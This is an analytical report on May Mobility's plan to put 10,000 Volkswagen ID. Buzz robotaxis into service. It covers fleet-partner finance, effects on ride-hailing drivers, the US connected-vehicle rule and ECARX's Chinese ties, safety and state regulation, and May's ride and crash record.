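A lender would worry about what a van would be worth if May got into difficulty. An ordinary ID. Buzz is easy to sell, but a used one with May's sensors is worth less than the buyer paid unless May is still running the software, and removing the kit costs money. Because the lender's risk would depend on May's survival as well as on the van, the lender might ask for a higher interest rate or a guarantee from May. A guarantee would return some of the risk to May, which wanted to avoid owning vehicles.

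Fleet partners also bear the cost of interruptions. If a regulator suspended the service after a crash, each $100,000 van would still lose about $55 in value a day. A three-month suspension would cost a partner with 1,000 vans about $5 million before interest, insurance and rent. A sensible partner would want May to share that loss, and the contract terms on this point, which are not public, could matter as much as the price.

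CaoCao might be one of the partners in Europe. Its agreement with May, which Vimal reported in June 2026, is only exploratory and came almost five months before May announced its choice of the ID. Buzz. CaoCao is one of the companies around the Chinese carmaker Geely, whose founder, Li Shufu, is also ECARX's largest shareholder. That connection could make the three companies easier to coordinate. It also gives CaoCao a reason to prefer a Geely vehicle to a Volkswagen, so it would be a mistake to count the agreement as demand for May's vans.

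Uber and Lyft could pay for some of the vans. Stumpf describes May's approach as "partner-first" and suggests that ride-hailing companies may be the first to get the vans from 2028. If he means they will offer the rides, this fits the arrangement Axios described. If a platform bought vans, the plan would have much stronger support, because the company with the best demand data would be risking its own money.

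### Ride-hailing drivers

A van that worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, would do the work of about two full-time drivers. A fleet of 10,000 would replace the work of roughly 21,000. Under the assumptions above, the fleet would provide about 1.4 million rides a week, nearly three times as many as Waymo provided in early 2026.

The fleet would hardly affect drivers as a group if it were spread around the world, since Uber alone has millions of drivers and couriers. But robotaxi companies concentrate their vehicles in a few cities. Each van in the example completes about 20 rides a day, so 500 vans would complete about 10,000. In a city with 50,000 ride-hailing trips a day, the vans would take a fifth of the trips if the total stayed the same.

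The total number of rides could grow if cheaper or more pleasant rides attracted people who now drive themselves. That would soften the effect on drivers, though a service with margins this thin has little room to cut prices. Some drivers would also leave as trips became scarcer, which would leave more work for each of the rest. Each driver's hourly earnings therefore may not fall as much as the number of trips that humans drive.

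In May 2025 Uber told investors that the roughly 100 Waymo cars on its app in Austin, Texas, were busier than 99% of the city's drivers, measured by trips completed per day. This is partly because a car can work longer than a person, and many ride-hailing drivers work part-time. The figure also depends on Uber's choice of which vehicle gets each request. It doesn't show whether Austin's drivers earned less. That would require comparing their hourly pay before and after the cars arrived, allowing for changes elsewhere in Texas, and the effect of only about 100 cars would be difficult to detect.

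Human drivers' mix of trips could change too. Robotaxis work only in set areas, so human drivers would keep the trips that start or end outside them, such as rides to a distant suburb. Those trips can pay well, but the driver often returns without a passenger. If robotaxis took most of the short city-centre rides, drivers would lose the work that fills the gaps between longer trips. May's service could have this effect in one city well before its whole fleet reached 10,000 vehicles.

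While the vans carried safety operators, they would have little effect on self-employed drivers. The service moves work from those drivers to staff. The safety operators' jobs are temporary by design, since the business does not make financial sense until May removes them.

### Depots and remote support

Ride-hailing drivers clean and refuel their cars, take them for repairs and park them at home overnight, and the app does not pay separately for any of this. Robotaxis need the same work done, so somebody has to pay workers to do it and rent a place for it.

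Space may be harder to find than workers. The April issue of Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) called real estate a bottleneck for robotaxis and predicted that companies would need billions of dollars for urban land, stronger grid connections and service hubs. In September, *Future of Mobility* described Fleetport, a planned network of hubs that would each store 100 to 250 robotaxis overnight and offer fast charging, cleaning and basic maintenance. Fleetport is meant for people who buy a few of Tesla's Cybercabs and have nowhere to keep them, but if May's partners used hubs of the same size, they would need 40 to 100 of them for 10,000 vans.

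Charging is part of what makes a depot difficult to plan. A van that drives 137 miles a day at half a kilowatt-hour per mile uses about 69 kilowatt-hours a day. A hub that charged 200 such vans over eight hours at night would draw an average of 1.7 megawatts, and more if many needed a fast charge at once. A fleet partner may have to wait a long time for a new grid connection that large, so it has to plan the depot well before it knows when May's vans will be ready.

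A depot's staff would plug in vans, clean cabins and sensors, change tyres and look for lost property. Some would need training to replace and recalibrate damaged lidars. If a hub for 200 vans employed 40 people across all shifts (an illustrative figure), the whole fleet would provide 2,000 such jobs. Most would probably pay by the hour and give workers less choice over when they work than driving for an app.

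Remote assistants help when the software cannot decide what to do, for example when a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. They usually answer a question or suggest a route, while the software continues to steer and brake. At one assistant for every ten vans, running the whole fleet would require 1,000 assistants on duty at a time, which means employing a little over 2,000. Other workers would answer passengers' calls or recover stranded vans.

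In this example, the depots and remote centres would employ about 4,000 people, while the vans would do the work of 21,000 full-time drivers. The jobs would also go to different people. A remote assistant can work in another state, or in another country if the rules allow it, while a driver in Atlanta who loses trips would have to apply for a job at a depot that may be across the city. May and its partners also have an incentive to shrink these teams, since having each assistant cover 20 vans would save about 25 cents per paid mile.

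## The rules the fleet must satisfy

May's vans need two kinds of permission in the United States. The Commerce Department restricts which companies can supply a vehicle's driving software and wireless equipment, while road safety regulators and the states decide whether the van can carry passengers without a driver. The Commerce rule is less familiar but could be harder to satisfy, because ECARX began in China and its largest shareholder is Li Shufu, the founder of Geely.

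### What the connected vehicle rule bans

The connected vehicle rule took effect in March 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it because Chinese and Russian companies may have to share data or allow remote access to vehicles in the United States.

The rule in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) applies to vehicles that communicate wirelessly and weigh up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded, including the ID. Buzz. From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell such a vehicle if a Chinese or Russian company designed, developed, made or supplied the software that directly runs its automated driving system or its wireless connections. From model year 2030, they may not import Chinese or Russian hardware for the wireless connections, such as cellular modems and Wi-Fi modules. For parts with no model year, the hardware ban starts on 1 January 2029.

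From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected vehicles in the United States, even if all the software comes from elsewhere. They also may not run a commercial service there with self-driving vehicles.

The software ban will apply to May's production vans from the start, because the next ID. Buzz sold in America will be a 2028 model. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, partway through the plan. Vans from that model year could go on sale in mid-2029, so if deliveries ran evenly from early 2028 until the 2031 deadline, the hardware ban would cover at least half of the American vans.

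The rules should be easier to satisfy for the road tests planned for early 2027. The software ban covers importing vehicles for sale and selling them, and May would do neither if it bought a few vans in the United States for its own tests. Vehicles from before model year 2027 are also exempt. But under the rule, installing a driving system is part of manufacturing a vehicle, so it is unclear whether a 2025 van with a driving system from 2027 would keep the exemption if May later sold it.

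### Whether ECARX counts as a Chinese company

A company counts as Chinese under the rule if its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration is in China. It also counts, wherever it is based, if Chinese companies, citizens or residents have the power to decide important matters for it. That power can come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority", board seats or contracts, and it counts even if nobody uses it. A company does not count as Chinese just because it employs Chinese citizens.

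ECARX has been moving its public identity out of China. In March 2025, ECARX (2025) announced its annual report from Shanghai and gave shareholders an address there. A year later, ECARX (2026) announced its annual report from London. But in Bloomberg's *Geely-Linked Car Electronics Maker Eager to Shed Chinese Roots* (2025), ECARX's chief executive said the company wanted to cut the share of revenue from its Chinese operations from 80% to about 50% by 2030. Revenue is only one sign of where a company has its main place of business, but a share as large as 80% suggests that ECARX's was still in China.

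The move to London also doesn't change who controls ECARX. Bloomberg describes the company as controlled by Li. If BIS agrees, ECARX counts as Chinese wherever its head office is. Even if BIS disagreed, any ECARX subsidiary registered in China would still count as Chinese, so the company could not have engineers there write the driving software for an American van.

### The rule applied to each part of the van

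May's own software is the simplest case, because May is an American company and its best-known foreign investors, Toyota and NTT, are Japanese. May still has to check any code it gets from other companies. The rule exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it and kept the changes private. It also exempts components from before 17 March 2026, as long as no company linked to a foreign adversary has altered or maintained them since.

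Whether the ban covers ECARX's engineering work depends on what the engineers produce. Designing a roof mount or a cooling system involves no software. Code that turns May's driving commands into brake signals is probably part of the automated driving system, and the ban would cover it if it ran on the main computer. If it ran on a small separate controller, it might be exempt as firmware, which is software that mainly controls one piece of hardware.

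Which company installs the driving system also matters. Under the rule, an American company that adds driving software to a finished vehicle for sale becomes a vehicle manufacturer. If ECARX did this through an American subsidiary that BIS considered Chinese-controlled, the subsidiary could not sell the vans, even with May's software in them.

In May 2026, ECARX expected to "deliver" the vehicles, which is close to that arrangement. The November version, in which ECARX helps fit May's kit, is safer as long as May handles the installation and sale. The rule may be one reason ECARX's role seems to have shrunk, but neither company has given an explanation.

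The hardware and software bans would apply differently to a driving computer from ECARX. The hardware ban covers only communications equipment, so it might not apply to a computer that just processes sensor data and drives the van. It would apply if the computer contained a modem or ran the wireless connections. In either case, the software ban would apply to ECARX's operating system and other supporting software. May could buy a bare computer from ECARX, load its own software and get the modem elsewhere, but ECARX would lose much of what it hopes to sell.

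The rule exempts equipment used only for sensing, including lidar, radar and cameras, as well as satellite positioning receivers. ECARX could therefore supply its planned ORCA lidar under the present rule, even if it made the lidar in China. The exemption does not cover software on the main computer that interprets the lidar's data, because the van needs that software to drive.

The German-built van should cause little trouble, since no Chinese shareholder controls Volkswagen. At least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year, the van's importer must certify to BIS that no Chinese or Russian company supplied the covered software. Volkswagen has to do this for the 2028 ID. Buzz anyway. May would probably need to file its own declaration for the driving system, particularly if ECARX or another foreign company contributed to it.

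### Why making parts outside China is not enough

The Next Web reported in May 2026 that ECARX would make the vehicles and sensors outside China to comply with American rules, and implied that this would be enough. ECARX's announcement does not mention where it would make them.

The rule covers design, development and supply as well as manufacture, so a modem made in Thailand is still banned if a Chinese-controlled company designed it. Moving the factory makes no difference to whether software is allowed. The sensors can come from China under this rule, but avoiding Chinese factories may still be sensible because of tariffs or possible future restrictions.

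BIS states that carmakers with close enough links to China may not sell new connected vehicles even if they build them in the United States. Polestar, an electric car brand in Geely's group, builds the Polestar 3 in South Carolina, but the Commerce Department has already refused to authorize the company's sales, according to Popa (2026) in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*.

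Volvo, which also belongs to Geely's group, was in the same position as Polestar but received approval, according to *U.S. Bans Polestar From Selling Cars* (King, 2026). *'Contrary To Law' Polestar Still Doesn't Understand Why It's Banned* (Kalmowitz, 2026) notes that the two brands share vehicles, software and production lines.

The two decisions make ECARX's chances of approval hard to judge, because a company linked to Geely can be approved and one with an American factory can still be refused. May might have a better case than Polestar because ECARX would be only a supplier. May could offer to inspect all of ECARX's code and to send every software update from May's own servers.

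### Authorization and the "regulatory determination"

BIS can authorize a transaction that the rule would otherwise ban. The company that imports the hardware or makes the vehicle, probably May, has to apply. It must identify the owners of the companies involved, explain what the software or hardware does, and assess how well it can keep the Chinese government from gaining access or influence. BIS may attach conditions, such as an outside audit.

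BIS is supposed to decide within 90 days but can extend that deadline. To begin selling vans with ECARX software in January 2028, May would have to apply by early October 2027, and much earlier to be safe. If BIS refused, May would have 45 days to appeal to a senior Commerce Department official.

An authorization normally lasts at least one model year or calendar year, and BIS can withdraw it at any time. A fleet partner that ordered vans over three years might therefore find that May could not legally deliver the last of them. May can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether the rule bans a planned transaction.

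In May 2026 ECARX said deployment was "subject to regulatory determination" but did not name the regulator. It could have meant an authorization or advisory opinion from BIS, which would fit ECARX's situation well, or permission to operate driverless vehicles. None of the coverage of the van plan reports a decision.

BIS does not publish its decisions on individual authorizations, so the companies could already have received one. But ECARX would have good reason to announce an approval, and refusals can also become public through company filings. Polestar disclosed in a financial report on 3 September that BIS had refused it authorization, according to DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026).

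### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* was still a bill when The Next Web also reported that it had "codified" further restrictions. Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin had introduced it three weeks earlier, on 29 April. Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026) dates the identical House bill to 11 May.

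The bill has since come much closer to passing. A Senate committee approved it in the summer, and its sponsors announced a deal between the two chambers in early December. Neither chamber had passed it as of 4 December (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026). The House may vote in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). The Senate would still have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it. Stumpf notes that the president has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America.

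The bill as introduced would replace some of BIS's judgement about control with fixed limits. It would ban a developer's driving software if companies based or registered in China owned more than 25% of the developer, and would set the limit for vehicle manufacturers at 15%. This could be a problem for ECARX, but the wording counts shares that Chinese companies own, directly or indirectly, so it might not count any that Li holds personally. Lawmakers have since amended the bill, and the final wording may count personal stakes too.

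Other parts of the introduced version would affect the van's design:

- The definition of driving software explicitly includes machine-learning models, and it leaves out the present exemptions for firmware and open-source code.
- The present exclusion for sensors is missing too, so it is less clear how the law would treat radar, which uses radio waves.
- The hardware list includes electronics that manage a battery, which Volkswagen would have to check for an electric van.

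The bill would make new authorizations harder to get by requiring the Commerce Department to have "clear and convincing evidence" of no undue risk and giving Congress 60 days to object. But authorizations issued before 2030 would normally remain valid until January 2032, just beyond May's deadline, so May should apply soon if it wants ECARX's software in its American vans. The bill also has an exception for testing, which May could probably use for its 2027 road tests.

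According to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), the latest House version would begin the vehicle and software bans in 2027 and the hardware ban in 2030, much like the present rule. The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Department extended them. The penalty would be $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so selling one illegal van for $100,000 could cost $1.5 million.

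### Security and the industry's objections

The *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Moreno, 2026) warns that connected cars can track people's movements and map the infrastructure around them, and that China could spy through them or take control of them remotely. It names Geely among the companies of concern. The argument is stronger for robotaxis than for ordinary cars, because a robotaxi's software already controls the steering and brakes and its cameras record the street all day. A malicious update to thousands of driverless vans could block roads in several cities at once.

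The industry objects mostly to the scope of the restrictions. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that handled the bill, wanted to narrow it. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports concerns that the bill could apply to European carmakers and raise costs for American makers of electric vehicles. Mercedes-Benz is an obvious example, since the Chinese carmaker BAIC and Li Shufu each own nearly 10% of it. Their stakes would exceed the 15% limit if counted together.

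The existing rule has disrupted some American companies. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford asked permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. But General Motors welcomed the committee's approval of the bill, which would tighten restrictions, in a statement published by Senator Slotkin's office.

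The bill is also openly meant to protect American carmakers from competition. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars a security threat and warns that they would undercut the American market. The security case is convincing for driving software and modems, but much weaker for seat belts and airbags, which were also on the hardware list in the bill as introduced, or for a minority shareholder with no say in how a company writes its code.

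### Federal safety standards

Even if May satisfies the Commerce Department, the van must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal rule requires the software to pass a driving test. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can order a recall if a vehicle is unsafe or does not comply.

An ID. Buzz that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors should not need an exemption from federal safety standards, because Volkswagen will already have certified it for a human driver. A company that alters a certified vehicle before its first sale must certify that it still complies. After the sale, federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers, repair businesses and rental companies from knowingly disabling required safety equipment. May therefore can't let its roof sensors weaken the van's crash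 protection or its computer interfere with the airbags.

Removing the steering wheel would free some space but would probably require an exemption from federal safety standards. The usual exemption lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year for two years. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would take four years and at least one renewal. NHTSA announced in 2025 that it planned to update several standards for vehicles without manual controls, which could eventually make such exemptions unnecessary.

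May would also need federal permission to import European vans for its tests if Volkswagen had not certified them to American standards. This is another reason to start with 2025 vans that are already in the country.

Congress is also considering changes to the federal rules. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a House bill, has sections on safety requirements for self-driving vehicles, vehicle testing, the ban on disabling safety equipment and the security of connected vehicles. A change to the ban could matter to May, since a driverless van may need to lock the steering wheel and pedals so that passengers cannot use them.

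### Crash reporting

NHTSA requires companies that develop or operate self-driving vehicles to report crashes under an order it first issued in 2021. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report many of the less serious ones monthly. The duty applies if the system was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if a safety operator then took over.

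NHTSA publishes much of this information, so the public can follow the ID. Buzz's crashes once testing starts. But the reports don't include how many miles each company drives. Ten reports in a year could be a bad record for a fleet of 20 vans and an excellent one for a fleet of 2,000. May would have to publish its mileage by vehicle and city before outsiders could calculate a useful crash rate.

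### Texas and California

State rules determine how quickly May can remove the safety operators. Texas, where May planned its first Uber service, has fairly light requirements. Since late May 2026, a company has needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must declare that its vehicles are insured, meet federal standards, and can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a safe state if the system fails. It must also give police and fire services a plan for dealing with the vehicles.

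The state relies largely on the company's statements, but it can suspend or cancel an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Cities can't add their own rules for self-driving vehicles. May has written instructions for police on handling its Siennas in Arlington, but it would need to revise them for the ID. Buzz because rescuers have to know where to cut the power on an electric van.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission issues further permits for carrying passengers. Under the commission's original rules, from 2018 and 2020, a company on a pilot permit could carry passengers but not charge them.

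In 2025 the motor vehicle department proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles at each stage. Ten vans, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would reach that total in about five weeks, so the mileage should not delay May much. The agencies' review of each application, and any pause after a serious crash, would probably delay it more.

Texas is therefore the easier place to start, especially as none of May's known American services is in California. But a planned worldwide fleet of 10,000 robotaxis would be harder to deploy without Los Angeles and San Francisco, where Waymo already has a large business. California's longer process could also help May, because approval there would be better evidence of safety than a company's own statement.

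### Japan and Europe

American permits do not carry over to other countries. Japan has allowed driverless Level 4 services since April 2023. The transport ministry must approve the vehicle's driving system, and the prefecture's police authority must permit the service, which has to stay within set areas and conditions. A paid service also needs the backing of a taxi company or another licensed transport business. May already works in Japan, but the ID. Buzz would need its own approval. Volkswagen has sold a right-hand-drive version there since 2025, so May would have a suitable van.

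The European Union has had a common approval process for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It originally covered only small series, which for passenger vehicles meant up to 1,500 of each type a year. A fleet of 10,000 would take almost seven years at that rate, although May does not plan to put all of its vans in Europe. The European Commission said in 2025 that it intended to widen the approvals.

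Individual countries still decide where the vehicles may operate. In Germany, the federal vehicle authority approves the vehicle and a state authority approves the operating area. The operator must also have a trained technical supervisor who can switch the system off remotely.

The American ban on Chinese-linked software does not apply in Japan or Europe, so May could use ECARX's software there even if BIS rejected it. The company would then have to maintain and separately test the software for two versions of the van. If the two versions used different computers, each computer would sell in smaller numbers, which would make it harder to halve the cost. The option to use ECARX's software might not last in Europe, because in January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk technology suppliers in sectors that include connected and automated vehicles.

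## May Mobility's record and the growth the plan requires

May Mobility has given more than 600,000 rides in total. Waymo gives about that many in nine days, based on Sacra's estimate of 500,000 paid rides a week in early 2026. May's fleet probably numbers in the dozens. To have 10,000 ID. Buzz vans by the end of 2031, May and its partners would have to expand that fleet more than a hundredfold, using a vehicle that May has not yet tested on the road.

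May also has experience carrying passengers with no safety operator on board, which most of its competitors lack. But it gained that experience in small services, mostly in suburbs and small towns.

### From town shuttles to ride-hailing

Before its deal with Uber, May gave rides mainly on campuses and in planned communities, according to InsideEVs. Its Arlington RAPID service joined the public transport network of Arlington, Texas, in 2021 and made over 28,000 trips in its first year, or about 77 a day, according to the encyclopedia article *May Mobility*. The article also lists pilots in two Indiana cities and May's first service in Japan, on the campus of Hiroshima University.

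The service in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, is typical in scale. Olson told the White House session in 2024 that it had opened in September 2022 and had five Toyota Siennas, which covered 5.1 square miles and more than 70 stops. Minnesota's transport department and a $5.5 million federal grant helped to fund it. It was meant to help residents live well without a car. A subsidised service can do that without making money, so this one is weak evidence that ride-hailing with the same vans would be profitable.

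Nordqvist is almost certainly mistaken in placing Grand Rapids in Michigan, which also has a city of that name. Olson's slides place it in Minnesota, and May Mobility's *Resources* page lists a September 2025 expansion in Itasca County, Minnesota, where Grand Rapids is the county seat.

May moved into ride-hailing with Lyft. The two companies announced their first fleet in Atlanta on 10 September 2025, ten months after May publicised the partnership. May also works in Japan. Its *News & Updates* page lists a service at a Toyota factory in Fukuoka, which uses Toyota's e-Palette electric shuttle, and a shuttle project with NTT in Nagoya.

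These are the main American services, including the one planned with Uber:

| Service | Start | Platform | Vehicles | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Rapids, Minnesota | September 2022 | goMARTI, a local on-demand service | Five Siennas in 2024 | None by September 2026 |
| Eden Prairie, Minnesota | By September 2026 | Unclear | Presumably Siennas | None by September 2026 |
| Atlanta, Georgia | September 2025 | Lyft | Siennas, number unclear | Probably on board |
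| Arlington, Texas | Due by March 2027 | Uber | Siennas | On board at first |

The entry for Atlanta is an inference from Nordqvist's account, which calls only the other two current services driver-out.

May seems to run fewer services than it did two years ago. May Mobility (2024) counted ten active deployments in November 2024 and expected 13 by the end of December. Nordqvist counts three commercial locations in the United States. The comparison is rough, because the older figure may include Japan and services that were not commercial. Still, May has probably closed several of its city shuttles while turning to ride-hailing. That may be sensible, but it means the company is not starting from a network that already grows every year.

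### Which deployments were driver-out

In November 2026 May cited three driver-out deployments, but EconoTimes does not name them. There are five candidates.

May's first driverless service was in Sun City, a retirement community in Arizona. The vans began driving on public roads there with safety operators in April 2023, according to METRO Magazine, and May removed the operators that December. The service ran on weekdays, according to Robotics and Automation News' *May Mobility launches first driverless transit service in Arizona*.

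Ann Arbor, May's home city, followed in November 2024. May gave visitors to a company event 30-minute rides in a test area of about two square miles. The company chose the area for its busier traffic, higher speeds and difficult weather.

In February 2025 May removed the operators from its service in Peachtree Corners, a suburb of Atlanta. Mass Transit's *May Mobility rolls out driverless microtransit vans* (2025) calls this May's first commercial driver-out service and describes the two earlier ones as demonstrations. The vans served eight fixed stops along one road on weekdays from 9:30 a.m. to 3 p.m., which avoids darkness and most of the rush hour.

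Grand Rapids and Eden Prairie bring the total to five. Three of the five were commercial (Peachtree Corners, Grand Rapids and Eden Prairie), so May probably meant those. Alternatively, the company could have repeated an old figure. In May 2025 it already had driverless operations in three cities, and a year later it wrote of driverless deployments in three states, which fits Arizona, Michigan and Georgia.

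May took about eight months to remove the operators in Sun City, five in Peachtree Corners, and between two and four years in Grand Rapids. Grand Rapids came after Ann Arbor, which was only May's second driver-out location in late 2024. A small town with snowy winters and 70 stops is harder to drive in than one road with eight stops, and most cities that could use hundreds of vans are harder still.

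### What the rides and miles count

May has published a running total of its rides for years, but it called them "autonomy-enabled" rides in 2024 and "commercial" rides in 2026. The totals look like one series, though May has not confirmed that it has counted rides the same way throughout.

| Date | Rides | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Over 400,000 | Not given |
| May 2025 | Nearly 500,000 | Not given |
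| May 2026 | Over 525,000 | Over 1.1 million |
| September 2026 | Over 550,000 | 1.1 million |
| November 2026 | Over 600,000 | 1.1 million |

Growth was uneven. The total rose by up to 100,000 in the six months before May 2025, when May Mobility and Uber announced their partnership. Over the next year it rose by perhaps 25,000 to 50,000, which is consistent with the closure of some city services. From May to November 2026 it rose by about 75,000, or about 3,000 a week. The pace has recovered, but it may be no higher than two years ago.

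The mileage figure is harder to explain. In May 2026, May Mobility described it as "autonomous miles commercially", so it should exclude test driving and miles that a person drove. It includes miles with a safety operator on board. It is unclear whether it includes trips to a pick-up without passengers.

The May 2026 totals average about 2.1 miles per ride. At that rate, the next 75,000 rides should have added more than 150,000 miles, but the published figure stayed at 1.1 million. Rounding could hide an increase of almost 100,000 miles, but the recent rides would then have averaged less than 1.3 miles each. More likely, May Mobility updated the ride count but not the mileage, in which case the true mileage is probably above 1.25 million.

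Most of the 600,000 rides had a safety operator on board, so Stumpf is wrong to call them all driverless. More than 400,000 took place before late November 2024, and until then May Mobility's only service without an operator was the weekday demonstration in Sun City. Excluding Sun City, the number of driverless rides cannot be much more than 200,000, or a third of the total.

The true figure is probably far lower, because many of the rides since 2024 also had operators. If Peachtree Corners had three vans that each gave four rides an hour, which is generous, 27.5 hours of service a week would amount to 330 rides a week, or about 17,000 a year. Adding a few months of driver-out service in Minnesota would leave the total in the tens of thousands. May could publish the figure, and would have good reason to do so before asking investors to value it as a driverless company.

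### Crashes and what the mileage can prove

May did not give crash or injury figures with its November totals. The coverage of the van plan mentions no fatal crash or federal investigation, but it does not discuss May's crash record, so the omission is not evidence that the record is clean.

May has had at least one collision, for which the California DMV (2025) holds a report dated 14 January 2025. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles to report any collision that causes damage or injury, however slight, so the report alone doesn't show that the crash was serious or that the software caused it.

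The best source for the rest of May Mobility's record is the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. A company can file several versions of a report on the same crash, so the number of reports may exceed the number of crashes. A useful count would group the crashes by injury and location and show whether a safety operator had taken over. It would also distinguish a van hit from behind at a red light from one that turned across a cyclist's path.

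Even a perfect record over 1.1 million miles would prove little about the risk of deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles of driving, so an average human driver would have roughly a 1% chance of a fatal crash over 1.1 million miles. A driver ten times as dangerous would still have almost a 90% chance of covering that distance without one.

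To show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below one per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen at an average rate r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A company with no fatal crash in N miles can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3 ÷ N.

At 50,000 miles a year each, 100 vans would take 60 years to drive that far, and the full fleet of 10,000 would take a little over seven months. May, like any other company of its size, will therefore have to expand long before it can show statistically that its vans kill fewer people than human drivers do. Until then, it has to rely on evidence from less serious crashes, closed-course tests and simulation.

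The formula should be applied to the driver-out miles, not the full 1.1 million, and at 2.1 miles per ride there can't be many more than 400,000 of them. A safety operator was on board for most of the 1.1 million miles and may have prevented crashes that the software alone would have caused. Nobody has established that the full total was free of fatal crashes, either.

Minor crashes are more informative because they are more common. American police record about two crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about two in 1.1 million miles, with a 10% to 15% chance of having none. Having no crashes would be mildly encouraging. Eight or more would be a bad sign, although robotaxi companies also report small bumps that most drivers would never report to the police. The type of road matters too, since a van on slow town streets will have fewer deadly crashes than one on a highway,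 and possibly more scrapes.

Olson told METRO Magazine that May tests every new software release in simulation and on the road before using it, and that a team monitors the vans remotely. These precautions are sensible, but May has not released their results with its totals, and those would be more persuasive than a description.

### How many vans May runs today

May keeps its fleet size private, but its ride count allows a rough estimate. From May to November 2026, the company gave about 430 rides a day. If each van gave 20 a day, the fleet would have about 21 vans. If each gave only five, which is plausible for a small-town service with short hours, it would have about 86. Vans used only for testing would be extra. The estimate would be lower if the company counts three people travelling together as three rides.

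The Grand Rapids fleet of five vans fits this range. Even if all ten deployments May had in November 2024 were that size, they would have used 50 vans in total. Fifty is a reasonable working figure for today's fleet, though the real number could easily be half or twice that.

### The deliveries the plan requires

Delivering ten thousand vans in the four years from 2028 to 2031 would take an average of 2,500 a year. A new vehicle programme starts below its average rate, because factory and workshop staff have to learn the job and the first city deployments have to go well before partners order more. If deliveries doubled every year, they would be about 670, 1,330, 2,670 and 5,330.

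In 2028, the first of those years, May would receive about 13 times as many vans as it probably has now. In 2031, the partners would have to put about 21 new vans into service every working day, each with calibrated sensors and a place to charge.

More than half of the vans would arrive in the final year, so until very late, outsiders could not tell from the fleet's size alone whether May Mobility would reach its target. The company would be on schedule with fewer than 4,700 vans at the end of 2030.

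If the first deliveries slipped to 2029 and then followed the same pattern, May would end 2031 with about 4,670 vans, less than half its target. To reach the target, it would need to receive about 1,430 vans in 2029 and double its annual deliveries in both 2030 and 2031.

Even the doubling pattern may overestimate deliveries in 2028. Monika reports that May aims to deliver its "first production vehicles" that year, which sounds more like dozens or a hundred than 670. If May received 100 vans in 2028, deliveries would have to more than quadruple every year, and about 7,700 would arrive in 2031.

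Replacing crashed or worn-out vans would add little to these numbers, since a van that enters service in 2028 and lasts five years would still be on the road at the end of 2031. The number of cities matters more. At 500 vans per city, May would need 20 cities, each with local testing, depots and enough passengers to keep the vans busy. If each of those 10,000 vans gave 20 rides a day, the fleet would give as many rides every three days as May has given in its entire history.

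### What the 2025 Uber agreement has delivered

May previously set a similar target in its 2025 partnership with Uber for thousands of vehicles. Uber said the first vehicles would start in Arlington by the end of 2025, with safety operators on board, and that more American cities would follow in 2026.

The Arlington launch has slipped by at least a year. In July 2025 May expected it before the end of that year. By December, Insurance Journal (2025) listed it among the launches and pilots that Uber planned for 2026. The company called the launch "upcoming" in May 2026, and its investor presentation in September gave a date between October 2026 and March 2027. There was no sign of passenger rides by early December 2026. The agreement therefore appears to have produced no public service so far, and the additional cities can't have followed on schedule.

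The delay is worrying because Arlington should have been an easy place to start. May had driven there since 2021, the Sienna was its established vehicle, and Texas has fairly light rules. The launch also didn't depend on removing the safety operators. The ID. Buzz plan has none of these advantages, except that May can perhaps choose a state with light rules.

May Mobility may have had a good reason to wait. It launched its fifth-generation driving system in May 2026 and said that the Arlington service would be among the first to use it. Starting with the old software and replacing it a few months later would have meant testing the service twice. If that is why the launch slipped, it was a reasonable decision about safety and cost, but a similar decision could delay the ID. Buzz.

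May has met other target dates. In February 2025 it planned to launch with Lyft in metro Atlanta later that year, and the first vans arrived in September. It also removed the operators in Peachtree Corners in early 2025, as it had said it would. Both projects were small, which suggests that May is fairly good at predicting when it can start a service with a few vans, but it has no record of predicting when it can run hundreds.

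May has also planned large fleets with more than one partner. ClickOnDetroit's *Ann Arbor's May Mobility to deploy autonomous vehicles globally with new partnership* reports that May and Via, a transit software company, planned to launch thousands of self-driving vehicles around the world. The plans with Via and Uber may overlap with the ID. Buzz plan, since one van could count towards more than one target. But May's fleet is probably too small to have met any of these targets.

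### How fast other fleets have grown

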